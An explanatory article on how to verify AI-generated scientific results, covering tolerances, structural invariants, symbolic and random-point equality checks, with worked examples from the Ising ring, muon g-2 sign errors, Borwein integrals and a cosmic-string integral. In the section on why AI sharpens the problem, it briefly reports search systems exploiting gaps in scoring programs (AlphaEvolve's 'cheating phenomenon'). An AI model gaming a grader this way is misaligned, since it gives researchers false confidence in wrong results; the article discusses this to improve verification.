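# Verifying AI-generated scientific results: numerical agreement, symbolic checks and structural invariants

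## What a numerical check shows and what it leaves open

To verify a formula, program or simulation, most people begin by running it at a few settings and comparing the output with values they already trust. AI systems now produce many such results, and the test programs that grade them often make the same comparison. It takes little effort and catches many blunders. But even when the numbers match, the formula may fail at other settings, the explanation of why it works may be false, or the program may solve a different equation from the intended one. A small physics problem shows how this happens.

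### A ring of spins

The Ising model is a simplified picture of a magnet. It replaces the atoms with spins, each of which is either +1 or −1, and gives neighbouring spins a lower energy when they are equal than when they differ. For $n$ spins $s_1, \dots, s_n$ arranged in a ring, the energy is $-J(s_1s_2 + s_2s_3 + \dots + s_ns_1)$, where $J$ is the strength of the coupling between neighbours.

At temperature $T$, measured in energy units, each configuration occurs with a probability proportional to exp(−energy/$T$). The sum of these weights over all $2^n$ configurations is the partition function, $Z$. Physicists want it because the average energy, the heat capacity and the other thermal properties all follow from it. Only the ratio $K = J/T$ matters for the ring:

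$$Z = \sum_{s} e^{K(s_1s_2 + s_2s_3 + \dots + s_ns_1)}$$

The brute-force method adds up the terms one by one. A laptop can do this almost instantly for six spins, which have 64 configurations, or for sixteen, which have 65,536. A hundred spins have about $10^{30}$ configurations, too many for any computer to add up.

The way round this is the transfer matrix, a technique that Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier introduced in 1941. Each term of the sum is a product of factors $e^{Ks_is_{i+1}}$, one for each neighbouring pair. Two spins have four combinations of values, so the possible factors fit into a 2-by-2 table:

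$$M = \begin{pmatrix} e^{K} & e^{-K} \\ e^{-K} & e^{K} \end{pmatrix}$$

Summing over a spin that two neighbouring pairs share is exactly the operation of multiplying two copies of $M$. Going once round the ring multiplies $n$ copies and ends on the spin where it began, so $Z$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $M^n$. By a standard result of linear algebra, that sum equals the sum of the $n$th powers of the eigenvalues of $M$. The eigenvalues are $e^K + e^{-K} = 2\cosh K$ and $e^K - e^{-K} = 2\sinh K$, which gives

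$$Z = (2\cosh K)^n + (2\sinh K)^n$$

Suppose an AI system returns only $(2\cosh K)^n$, which we call the truncated formula. This is an easy mistake to make, because treatments of very long chains keep only the largest eigenvalue.

### How the truncated formula passes

To test it, someone computes $Z$ by brute force for a small ring. The result is the reference value, meaning a value trusted enough to compare against. Reference values can also come from another method, an expert or a measurement. The tester also needs a tolerance, the largest discrepancy that still counts as a match, because computer arithmetic rounds, so two correct calculations rarely agree to the last digit. Numerical agreement means the candidate matches the reference values at the chosen test points to within the tolerance.

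A tolerance of one part in a million is a realistic choice. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Exploring Structures in Physics Problems*, set exactly that limit when they tested AI agents on Ising-type problems of up to 16 spins, with brute force as the reference. For the ring, the relative error of the truncated formula is

$$\frac{(2\sinh K)^n}{Z} = \frac{\tanh^n K}{1 + \tanh^n K}$$

With positive $K$ and a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, the outcomes are:

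| $K$ | $n = 6$ | $n = 10$ | $n = 14$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁷, pass | 9.7 × 10⁻¹¹, pass | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, pass |
| 0.2 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵, fail | 9.0 × 10⁻⁸, pass | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, pass |
| 0.5 | 0.96%, fail | 0.044%, fail | 0.002%, fail |
| 1 | 16%, fail | 6.2%, fail | 2.2%, fail |

At $K = 0.1$ the truncated formula passes at every size in the table. This is a false pass, meaning that the check has accepted a wrong result. With six spins the formula passes only narrowly, and a stricter tolerance would catch the error. With fourteen spins the discrepancy is close to the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, so no usable tolerance would catch it. The mistake is therefore harder to detect in larger rings, even though they look like the harder test. At low temperature the error is much larger, approaching 50% as $K$ grows, because the ring has two configurations of lowest energy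 (all spins up and all spins down) and the truncated formula counts only one.

A popular sanity check, setting $K = 0$, also fails to detect the missing term. Every weight then equals 1, so $Z$ must equal the number of configurations, $2^n$. The truncated formula also gives $2^n$, because $\sinh 0 = 0$ makes the missing term vanish.

Tolerances also cause trouble when people apply them to questions that have no room for approximation. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of reviving old software with coding agents, describes three criteria that required success on only 90% of cases. With 13 circuit designs, 12 successes earned full marks, so a circuit with a proven counterexample passed. A relative error of one in a million may be harmless rounding, but a counterexample is never harmless, so a percentage threshold is the wrong test for it. Checks can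 also reject correct results. Of the 28 defects the study found in its test programs, 24 were false negatives and 2 were false positives, and in all but one case the researchers had at first blamed the model.

### Checking the formula itself

The error in the truncated formula comes out quickly once someone stops substituting numbers and looks at the expression. Take three spins. Two of the eight configurations have all spins equal and contribute $e^{3K}$ each. The other six have one agreeing pair and two disagreeing pairs, and contribute $e^{-K}$ each. So the true partition function is

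$$2e^{3K} + 6e^{-K}$$

while the truncated formula, multiplied out, is

$$e^{3K} + 3e^{K} + 3e^{-K} + e^{-3K}$$

Each coefficient should count the configurations with a particular energy. Flipping every spin in the ring leaves the energy unchanged, because each product $s_is_{i+1}$ keeps its sign. Configurations therefore come in pairs of equal energy, and every coefficient must be even. For $n = 3$, all four coefficients of the truncated formula are odd, so the formula is wrong. This check requires no reference value, tolerance or choice of $K$. It also rules out the truncated formula for any other $n$, because the leading term $e^{nK}$ always has coefficient 1.

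The pairing of configurations is an example of a structural invariant, a property that every correct answer must have whatever the values of the parameters. Other examples include symmetries, conserved quantities and properties of the interaction graph, the diagram of which parts of a system act on which. In the ring, the graph is a closed loop. A walk round it ends at the spin where it started, so the sign must change an even number of times, and the number of disagreeing neighbouring pairs must be even. Yet the truncated formula contains $e^{K}$ and $e^{-3K}$, the weights for one and three disagreeing pairs. These terms also show the source of the error, which is that $(e^K + e^{-K})^n$ treats the $n$ neighbouring pairs as agreeing or disagreeing independently of each other, and in a closed ring they cannot.

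A symbolic check also works on the formula, but it compares the formula exactly with another expression. Subtracting the true three-spin result from the truncated one and simplifying leaves $-(2\sinh K)^3$, the missing term with its sign reversed. This can be done by hand or with a computer algebra system (software such as SymPy or Mathematica that manipulates formulas exactly). A difference of zero would have proved the three-spin formula correct for every $K$, but it would not have shown anything about four spins. A symbolic check requires a second expression, which may not exist for a new result.

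Structural checks do not make numerical ones unnecessary. Suppose the AI had instead returned $2(2\cosh K)^{n-1}$, which is the correct partition function for an open chain, a ring with one link cut. All its coefficients are even and it gives $2^n$ at $K = 0$, so it passes both of those tests. A brute-force calculation shows that it is off by about 0.5% for six spins at $K = 0.1$, a setting at which the truncated formula passed. A violated invariant proves a formula wrong, but many wrong formulas share the invariants of the right one. Zhao and Zhao reached a compatible view from their experiments. They judged numerical checks weak on their own and proposed adding symbolic checks and structural invariants to them.

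### What the result asserts

Whether the truncated formula is wrong depends on what someone claims it describes. Physicists often want the free energy per spin, $-T\ln Z/n$, in a system so large that $n$ is effectively infinite. Dropping the second term changes this quantity by 2.6% for six spins at $K = 1$ and by about one part in $10^{14}$ for a hundred spins. As $n$ goes to infinity, the change vanishes at any temperature above zero. The truncated formula is therefore good for the free energy per spin of a very long chain, but wrong as the partition function of a ring of $n$ spins. The algebra is the same in both cases, so a checker who has only the formula cannot tell whether it is an error.

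An AI-generated result may be a value, a formula, a mechanism or a statement about nature, and evidence that supports one of these may provide almost no support for another.

A numerical check can settle a claim that a quantity has a particular value, to within the tolerance, provided the reference value is correct. For example, the truncated formula gives $Z = 65.946$ for six spins at $K = 0.1$, which is accurate to all five figures.

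A formula gives infinitely many values, and agreement at a finite number of points cannot establish all of them unless a further argument limits what the formula could be. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by repeated variation and scoring, to construct sets of points containing a line in every direction, in finite spaces whose size depends on a prime number. A second AI system, Deep Think, then derived formulas for the number of points in the sets. The researchers compared the formulas with the actual counts for several primes and said that a match gave them "some confidence" in Deep Think's proof. In one instance, they also obtained a formal proof, which a program checks step by step, to be certain of the result for all the primes in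 question. In four dimensions there was no exact formula to compare with the counts, so they had to check the argument by hand.

A claim about mechanism concerns why the formula holds, or which piece of mathematics makes the problem solvable. The claim that pairs in a ring agree or disagree independently gives a false mechanism, yet at $K = 0.1$ it would match the numerical results. *Exploring Structures in Physics Problems* reports the same problem with AI agents, whose programs computed correct values but mislabeled the method. The mechanism matters because a physicist who believes the pairs are independent will carry that assumption over to the next problem, where it may cause serious errors. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) makes a related distinction between successful prediction and an explanation that exposes mechanisms and relations scientists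 can use.

Finally, a result may include a claim about nature, for instance that a particular crystal behaves like the ring. Checking the mathematics of $Z$ cannot test this claim, because the exact formula follows from the assumption that each spin interacts only with its two neighbours. Whether the atoms in the crystal do so has to be measured.

Correct calculations can lead to a false physical conclusion, and a theory can match measurements before anyone has proved that it is mathematically sound. Physicists test much of their statistical analysis on simulated data, where they know the right answer because they chose it. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) warn in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* that if the simulation leaves out some of the physics or misdescribes the detector, the bias can run through the whole analysis and produce a false discovery, even though every calculation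 agreed with its reference. Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, makes predictions that match measurements, so most physicists take it as true, but whether it has a sound mathematical footing has long been an open problem. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that one of its models had proved that the theory exists mathematically. It has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. The theory's agreement with measurements doesn't show whether the proof is correct.

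### Why AI sharpens an old problem

People dropped terms and trusted a few matching numbers long before AI, but results now arrive faster. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Experts typically need months or years to review a major result. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The cause was a single sign error, about as small a slip as a missing term. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the error invalidated the argument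 of one paper and affected two related ones, and that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts for other faults. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes the general difficulty that systems can generate candidates faster than experts can review them.

The supply of reviewers was already strained. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites data from a large manuscript-submission system showing that researchers accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. It also cites a survey of scientists who say AI saves them time, in which 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking what the AI produced. Some AI results are easier to check than others. A program can be run, and rerunning a numerical result takes little effort if someone has kept the code. But people will then rely on the easy checks, even for claims that those checks cannot support.

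The other change is that many AI systems search for whatever passes the test, whereas a physicist who derives a formula and then compares it with a brute-force calculation has not chosen the formula for its score. If a check passes one wrong candidate in a thousand, a pass is strong evidence for a single formula. But a system that submits ten thousand wrong candidates will get about ten false passes, and those are the ones it will output. If the only test points for the ring lie at $K = 0.1$ or below, the truncated formula and the true one both get a perfect score, and a search that favours short expressions will select the truncated one.

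Georgiev and colleagues encountered this with AlphaEvolve and called it a "cheating phenomenon". In some problems a quantity had to stay positive everywhere, but the scoring program tested it only at separate points, so the search found candidates that exploited the gaps. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve on a problem in algebraic geometry, found that some apparently perfect scores came from a weak set of tests or a defect in the scoring. The system's visual display helped expose these cases by showing the researchers more than the score.

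## Designing a numerical comparison that can expose an error

A match counts as evidence only if a wrong result would probably have failed the same comparison. Whoever designs the comparison controls that probability by choosing the source of the reference value, the test points, the number of digits and the tolerance. They should also count the constants adjusted to get the match.

### Where the reference value comes from

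A good reference shares as little as possible with the candidate. A brute-force calculation is the best reference where it is feasible, as with the small rings of spins, because it uses only the definition. In harder problems the reference is usually someone else's calculation, which may contain the same error as the candidate, as happened with calculations of the muon's magnetic moment.

The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, behaves like a tiny magnet, and the number $g$ gives its strength. In the simplest theory, $g$ is exactly 2, so physicists study the small excess, $a = (g-2)/2$. They can measure and predict $a$ very precisely, and a gap between the two values might be a sign of unknown particles. The prediction is a sum of many contributions, including the pion-pole term, which describes photons that interact by exchanging a pion, a short-lived particle.

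In the 1990s two groups calculated this term and obtained −5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ and −5.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a third also found a negative value. Knecht and Nyffeler (2001), in *Hadronic light-by-light corrections to the muon g-2*, then did more of the work analytically and obtained +5.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. When they used the same simplified description of the pion as the earlier groups, their result differed only in sign.

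A vote would have gone three to one for the negative sign, and it would have been wrong. Knecht, Nyffeler and colleagues, in *Hadronic Light-By-Light Scattering Contribution to the Muon g-2*, supplied an argument that hardly relied on the disputed calculation. They considered an imaginary pion with no size. For such a pion the term grows without limit as the calculation includes photons of higher and higher energy. If $\Lambda$ is the highest energy included, the growth is proportional to $C(\ln \Lambda)^2$, and $C$ can be found without doing the difficult integral. The prediction for $a$ cannot depend on an arbitrary energy scale that physicists introduce for bookkeeping. This requirement fixes $C$ from one simpler integral and a quantity that physicists already knew from the theory of pion decay:

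$$C = \frac{1}{48}\left(\frac{N_C\,m}{\pi F_\pi}\right)^2 \approx 0.0248$$

Here $N_C = 3$ is the number of quark colours, $m$ is the muon's mass and $F_\pi$ is a measured constant of the pion. The bracket is squared, so $C$ is positive. A real pion has a size, but any correct formula for the term must approach this result as the size shrinks to zero. Knecht and Nyffeler's formula does, with a coefficient of about +0.025. An overall sign error would have made the coefficient −0.025. The new sign reduced the gap between measurement and prediction from 2.6 standard deviations to 1.5, which removed much of the apparent evidence for unknown particles.

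Both earlier groups rechecked their work and found mistakes. Bijnens, Pallante and Prades, in *Comment on the Pion Pole Part of the Light-by-Light Contribution*, report that they had done the calculation twice, independently, within their collaboration. Both versions had the correct sign on paper, but the group introduced the same sign error into both when entering the overall factor into the integration program. The two results agreed with each other and with earlier work, so the group "saw no reason to doubt" them. Hayakawa and Kinoshita, in *Comment on the sign of the pseudoscalar pole contribution*, traced their unrelated mistake to the way an algebra program handled one symbol.

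Unrelated mistakes led to the same wrong answer because a sign can be wrong in only one way. If two groups make unrelated errors in a numerical factor, they will almost certainly get different wrong numbers and notice the disagreement. Agreement is therefore much weaker evidence for a sign than for a numerical factor. Kinoshita and two co-workers had obtained the correct positive sign in 1985 because two sign errors happened to cancel. Later work corrected one of the errors, which made the result wrong.

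Before trusting a reference, a checker should list what the reference shares with the candidate result, including the starting formula, the software and the conventions. A special case whose answer follows from a different argument can be a better reference than a second full calculation.

### Which points to compare

The pion of zero size is an extreme test point. Such points can matter even when every ordinary one matches perfectly, as a family of integrals that David and Jonathan Borwein published in 2001 shows. It begins with

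$$\int_0^\infty \frac{\sin x}{x}\,dx = \frac{\pi}{2}, \qquad \int_0^\infty \frac{\sin x}{x}\cdot\frac{\sin (x/3)}{x/3}\,dx = \frac{\pi}{2}$$

The next integral has another such factor with $x/5$, the one after that adds $x/7$, and so on. The value is exactly $\pi/2$ for seven integrals in a row, up to the one that adds $x/13$. Adding $x/15$ makes it fall short by about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹. *Integration by differentiation* (2016) gives the exact relative shortfall as a 19-digit number divided by a 30-digit one, or about 1.47 × 10⁻¹¹. *When random walkers help solving intriguing integrals* (Majumdar and Trizac, 2019) reports that the discrepancy was first found numerically and attributed to a software bug.

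They explain the break with a large crowd of people who all start at zero on a line. Each person takes a random first step of up to 1 to the left or right, which spreads the crowd evenly between −1 and 1. The next step is up to 1/3, the one after that up to 1/5, and so on. The integral equals $\pi$ times the density of people at zero. After the first step this density is 1/2, so the integral is $\pi/2$. Later steps blur the edges of the crowd, but the density at zero stays the same until people near the edges can reach it. The edges are 1 away from zero, and the later steps cover at most $1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + \dots$ in total. As long as this sum is below 1, the integral is exactly $\pi/2$. The sum is 0.955 when it ends with 1/13 and 1.022 when it ends with 1/15, so the pattern has to break at 15.

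The same picture gives the size of the break. The integral is $\pi/2$ times the probability that the later steps together carry a person no further than 1 from where they were after the first step. With seven later steps the total can exceed 1 only if all seven go the same way and nearly as far as they can, because the maximum is only 1.0218. All the possible combinations of steps fill a seven-dimensional box, and those that go too far occupy two tiny corners of it. Dividing the volume of the corners by the volume of the box gives

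$$2\cdot\frac{0.0218^7}{7!}\cdot\frac{3\cdot5\cdot7\cdot9\cdot11\cdot13\cdot15}{2^7} \approx 1.47\times10^{-11}$$

which agrees with the exact fraction.

The first seven integrals, through the case ending in $x/13$, equal $\pi/2$ exactly, so computing them to more digits would not have revealed that the next one differs. Checking more cases is not reliable either. Majumdar and Trizac describe a related family with an extra factor of $\cos x$, in which the pattern holds for 56 cases and first fails at $x/113$, because in this family the sum must exceed 2 before the pattern breaks.

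Varying the coefficients, which the sequence kept fixed, would have helped expose the error. *An approach to Borwein integrals* (2024) states the condition for arbitrary factors, $\sin(a_jx)/(a_jx)$. The simple value holds while the first coefficient, $a_1$, exceeds the sum of the others. With just three factors, whose coefficients are 1, 0.6 and 0.6, the last two add up to 1.2, and the crowd argument gives exactly 35/36 of $\pi/2$. Almost any numerical integration would detect this 2.8% error. The error was much smaller in the original sequence because its coefficients shrink, so the sum of those after the first only slightly exceeds 1 when the simple value stops holding.

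Test points should therefore be of several kinds. Some should be generic, with no special relation between the parameters, because errors often vanish at special values, as the missing term in the spin ring did at $K = 0$. Random choice is an easy way to get generic points, but it is poor at finding an error confined to a small region. If a formula is wrong on 1% of the range, a hundred random points have a 37% chance of missing the error. Other points should therefore be extreme, with very large or small values, or at limits where the answer is known. At least a few should lie outside the range used to find the formula, and in more than one direction, since the Borwein pattern holds over a long extension in one direction but fails quickly in another.

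### How many digits and what tolerance

Extreme points help only if the comparison is fine enough to notice the difference. The crowd argument also gives the shortfall in later members of the Borwein family:

| Last factor | 1/3 + 1/5 + … to the last factor | Relative shortfall from π/2 |
|---|---|---|
| $x/13$ | 0.955 | 0 |
| $x/15$ | 1.022 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| $x/17$ | 1.081 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| $x/19$ | 1.133 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
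| $x/21$ | 1.181 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

A tolerance of one part in a million, which caught many errors in the ring, would accept $\pi/2$ in every row.

The tolerance should come from the error in the reference value. A checker can estimate that error by repeating the reference calculation with more digits or a finer grid and seeing how much the result changes. A tolerance slightly above this change allows for numerical error and little else. The tolerance is best set before looking at the comparison, because it is tempting to loosen it when the result otherwise looks right.

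If a small discrepancy remains, repeating the calculation with more digits can show where it comes from. Rounding error shrinks with more digits, while the discrepancy from a wrong formula settles at a fixed value. In the Borwein case ending in $x/15$, it would have settled at 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ whether the computer worked with 20 digits or 50. That would have been good evidence against rounding, but a bug in the integration method could behave the same way, which is why the condition on the sum is so valuable.

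High precision in the reference does not rule out other kinds of error. *Hadronic Light-by-light Scattering Contribution to Muon g-2* (Hayakawa, Kinoshita and Sanda, 1996) evaluated a close relative of the pion-pole term with 5 million sampling points in each of 20 rounds. The result was precise to about one part in a thousand, but it had the wrong sign. Hayakawa and Kinoshita had put the sum of all the contributions of this type at (−7.9 ± 1.5) × 10⁻¹⁰. The corrected value was +9.0 × 10⁻¹⁰, a change of about eleven times the stated uncertainty. An error bar of this kind covers the sources of error that the researchers considered, which do not include a mistake in the algebra. Nyffeler's *Hadronic light-by-light scattering contribution to the muon g-2* later gave a more cautious (+8 ± 4) × 10⁻¹⁰ and cited several unsolved problems.

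### How many constants someone adjusted

A match is also weaker evidence if the formula could be adjusted to fit the reference values. A straight line has two adjustable constants and can pass through any two points, so agreement with two points is no evidence that the line is correct, and testing it requires a third.

The number of adjustable constants in a formula is a good guide to how impressive a match is, but it does not identify the right formula. Majumdar and Trizac recall the problem of placing $n$ points on a circle and joining every pair with a straight line, with no three lines crossing at the same place. The lines cut the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions as $n$ goes from 1 to 5. The formula $2^{n-1}$ matches all five values with no adjustable constants. A fourth-degree polynomial has five and can fit any five values, so it looks like a much worse explanation. The two formulas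 first differ at $n = 6$, where $2^{n-1}$ gives 32 and the polynomial gives 31. The correct count is 31, and the polynomial is correct for every $n$.

A formula with enough constants can even predict the future accurately without containing the underlying law. If Mars moves round the Sun in a fixed ellipse, each of its two coordinates is a sum of waves with periods of one Martian year, half a year, a third of a year and so on. Fourteen adjustable numbers (six waves for each coordinate, one constant offset and the length of the year) are enough to give the position of Mars at any date to within a millionth of half the ellipse's length. Ancient astronomers did something similar when they described the planets by circles moving on circles.

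This description would pass a test on dates centuries after the data used to fit it, which looks like a test outside the original range. But it couldn't predict the motion of a planet twice as far from the Sun without fourteen new numbers. Newton's law of gravity predicts the motion of both planets from the mass of the Sun and each planet's position and velocity at one moment. A test has to use another orbit to expose this difference. A neural network trained on planetary positions, which may have millions of adjustable numbers, needs the same kind of test. If it predicts more orbits of the kind it trained on, that supports a claim about those orbits. Supporting a claim that it has found the law of gravity would require testing the forces it implies, including on orbits of a very different shape and size.

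### The cosmic-string integral

All of these choices come together in a result that an AI system produced in early 2026. Cosmic strings are hypothetical threads of energy left over from the early universe. A loop of string would give off gravitational waves at a series of frequencies, and physicists want to know the power at each. For one type of loop, the power at the $N$th frequency is proportional to $I(N,\alpha)/N^2$, where $\alpha$ is an angle that describes the shape of the loop and

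$$I(N,\alpha)=\int f(e_1)\,f(e_2)\,d\Omega, \qquad f(t)=\frac{2\sin^2\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}N\pi(1-t)\right)}{1-t^2}$$

The integral runs over all directions in space, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the cosines of the angles between a direction and two axes separated by an angle $\alpha$. The denominator of $f$ is zero in some directions, which makes the integral hard to evaluate both analytically and numerically. Earlier attempts, including one with AI assistance, had produced only partial solutions.

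In *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery*, Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2026) combined Gemini Deep Think, a Google model built for long chains of reasoning, with tree search, which repeatedly returns to the most promising partial solutions and tries new continuations. Each candidate was a mathematical expression with a Python function to evaluate it. A scoring program ran the function at random parameter values and compared the output with a high-precision numerical integration. If the function crashed or gave the wrong value, the program sent the error message and the size of the discrepancy back to the model. The search went through about 600 candidates, and this feedback eliminated more than 80% of them for algebraic errors or numerical breakdown. Once a method had succeeded, the researchers forbade it in the prompt so that the model would look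 for a different one, and they ended up with six methods.

The comparison was strong in several respects. The reference came directly from the definition of the integral, so it shared no steps with the derivations. The final formula has no fitted constants, and the researchers compared it with direct integration over a range of $N$ and $\alpha$. Agreement among the six methods is weaker evidence than six independent derivations would be, because one model produced them all and several start from the same expansion.

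The search also shows how a numerical check can reject a correct formula. Three of the methods expand the integrand in powers, which is mathematically valid but involves subtracting huge numbers. At $N = 20$ some terms reach about $10^{26}$ and must cancel almost completely. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so rounding errors can be as large as $10^{10}$. One of the three methods failed completely at $N = 20$, although all six had been similarly accurate for $N$ below about 15. In code for a power-series method, the model set the working precision to at least 60 digits. A checker who sees a formula fail should therefore try more digits before discarding it.

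The researchers then asked for a simpler formula that would hold when $N$ is large. The model's first answer contained only the leading term, and a comparison with numerical values showed that this was not accurate enough. They asked for the next term, which came as an infinite series, and with further prompting the model found a closed form:

$$I \approx \frac{4\pi}{\sin^2\alpha}\left[\gamma+\ln(N\pi)+\ln(\sin\alpha)+\cos\alpha\,\ln\!\left(\tan\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)\right]$$

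where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant. They compared it with the exact solution at $N = 10$, 100 and 1000. The two curves moved together as $N$ grew, while at $N = 10$ the exact values still oscillated around the simple formula.

The choice of angle can determine whether such a test exposes an error. Suppose someone keeps only $\gamma + \ln(N\pi)$ in the bracket. At $\alpha = 90°$, a natural first choice for a quick test, the two missing terms are both zero, so the incomplete formula agrees with the full one for every $N$, and higher precision would not reveal the error. At $\alpha = 0.5$ radians, about 29°, the missing terms add up to −1.93, and the incomplete formula is 29% too large even at $N = 1000$. The relative error shrinks very slowly as $N$ increases, because the leading term grows only logarithmically.

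The numerical score missed an omitted factor of $4j+1$ in one of the six methods. A larger version of the model found the error later, when a researcher opened a new session, gave it the intermediate results and asked it to check and simplify the proofs. The score depended on the Python function, and the factor may have been missing only from the written derivation, which could explain why the score did not detect the error. Correcting it also allowed the model to turn an infinite sum in another method into a finite expression.

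People contributed a good deal to the solution, although the abstract describes the problem as solved "autonomously". They set up the problem and the scoring, banned the methods already found, started the session that led to the finite expression, and decided which approximation to ask for and when it was good enough. Brenner and colleagues call the later stage a handoff between human and AI, and they do not claim that the problem has deep significance for physics. Every comparison they made took the integral as given, so the results support the solution of the integral but do not show whether real cosmic strings radiate this way.

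### What numerical comparison does well

Numerical comparison is usually the right place to start, despite its gaps. A program tested 600 derivations, more than a person could have read carefully, and eliminated most of them before anyone had to read them. One confirmed mismatch refutes a formula, however convincing its derivation looks. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) recommends having a model write code to test small cases of a conjecture before anyone attempts a general proof, since a counterexample saves the effort of trying to prove something false.

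Numerical comparison is also useful for locating an error once people know there is one. Hayakawa and Kinoshita's result had the opposite sign from the new one, and the mistake could have been anywhere in a long calculation. They first rechecked their original calculation step by step and got the old negative value again. Then they put the integrals that Knecht and Nyffeler had published into their own integration program and got a value of the same size as their old result, but positive. Both groups had therefore done the integration correctly, and the disagreement had to come from an earlier stage.

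They next used a program called FORM to work through Knecht and Nyffeler's derivation of the integrand, and obtained the opposite sign from the published expression. They tried two formulas for extracting the magnetism from the calculation, but both gave the old negative result because they ran both in FORM. Knecht and Nyffeler had used another program, REDUCE, so it was possible that FORM handled something differently from what its users expected.

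They suspected the epsilon tensor, a table of numbers that appears twice in the pion-pole term. It has 24 non-zero entries, each +1 or −1, so the sum of their squares is 24 in ordinary four-dimensional space. In space-time, each of the three space directions contributes a factor of −1, so the result must be −24. REDUCE gave −24, but FORM, as they had set it up, gave +24. When they replaced the product of the two tensors with its written-out expansion and reran the calculation, the pion-pole term came out positive.

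## Testing whether two formulas are the same

In the last of the muon errors, one program evaluated a product as +24 when it equals −24. Seeing that those two numbers differ doesn't require a tolerance. A checker who has a second expression to compare with an AI-generated formula, such as a published result or a brute-force sum, can often compare the two just as exactly.

### Reducing the difference to zero

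The simplest method is to have a computer algebra system simplify the difference between the two expressions, as with the three-spin formulas earlier. A result of zero proves that they are equal, but only under the assumptions the user has declared about the symbols. The standard example is $\sqrt{x^2}$, which equals $x$ only when $x$ is not negative. At $x = -3$ it is $+3$. SymPy therefore leaves $\sqrt{x^2}$ unsimplified until the user declares $x$ positive. *Simplifying expressions in SymPy* (Cook, 2026) gives a less obvious example. The expressions $\sqrt{x-1}\,\sqrt{x+1}$ and $\sqrt{x^2-1}$ agree for $x \ge 0$, but at $x=-2$ the first is $i\sqrt3 \cdot i = -\sqrt3$ and the second is $+\sqrt3$. SymPy simplifies one to the other once the user declares $x$ non-negative.

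It is tempting to declare every symbol positive until the difference disappears. Suppose an AI system writes the partition function of the spin ring as

$$(2\cosh K)^n + \left(e^{2K}+e^{-2K}-2\right)^{n/2}$$

The second bracket is the square of $2\sinh K$, so for positive $K$ this equals the correct formula for every $n$. But $K$ is negative in materials whose neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions. For three spins at $K=-1$, the true value is 16.4 and the new formula gives 42.4. A checker who had declared $K$ positive would have a valid proof, but it would not apply to these materials.

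The opposite mistake is to conclude that two expressions differ because the software could not reduce their difference to zero. Simplification tries rewriting rules and may not find the right sequence. SymPy's tutorial describes the method as "not infallible", and no improvement could make it infallible. In 1968 Daniel Richardson considered expressions built from a variable, the rational numbers and a few constants such as π, using addition, multiplication, sines, exponentials and absolute values. He proved that no program can correctly decide, for every such expression, whether it is zero everywhere. The theorem does not rule out deciding any particular expression, and for polynomials multiplying everything out always works. But a grading program that marks an answer wrong because the difference did not simplify to zero will reject some correct answers.

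When the difference between two expressions won't simplify, the checker can substitute numbers for the variables. If the result is far larger than any possible rounding error, the expressions are different. If it is zero to fifty digits at several points, they are probably equal, and it is worth looking for another way to prove it. SymPy's `equals` function evaluates both expressions numerically at random points.

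### Random points in exact arithmetic

For polynomials, we can bound the chance that a wrong formula passes a random evaluation test. A nonzero polynomial of degree $d$ in one variable has at most $d$ roots. If we pick $x$ at random from a set $S$ containing $|S|$ numbers, the chance of hitting a root is therefore at most $d/|S|$.

The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this bound to any number of variables, each chosen independently from $S$, with $d$ now the largest sum of exponents in any term. To see why, let $x^i$ be the highest power of one variable, $x$, in the polynomial. Its coefficient is a polynomial of degree at most $d-i$ in the other variables, so it vanishes with probability at most $(d-i)/|S|$. If it does not vanish, the whole polynomial has degree $i$ in $x$ and vanishes with probability at most $i/|S|$. Adding these two bounds shows that the polynomial vanishes with probability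 at most $d/|S|$.

The set has to be large for this to be useful, and the arithmetic has to be exact. Working modulo a prime $p$ achieves both. Every number is replaced by its remainder on division by $p$, so nothing grows larger than $p$ and nothing rounds. Division also works, except by zero. Modulo 101, for instance, 1/3 is 34, because 3 × 34 = 102 leaves a remainder of 1. Mathematicians call this system of $p$ remainders a finite field. With $p = 2^{31}-1$, about two billion, a nonzero polynomial of degree 20 vanishes at a random point with probability at most

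$$\frac{20}{2^{31}-1} \approx 9.3\times10^{-9}$$

and at two independent points with probability below $10^{-16}$. A search that submitted ten thousand wrong formulas of this degree would have less than a one in ten thousand chance of getting even one past a single random point, provided it could not see the point in advance.

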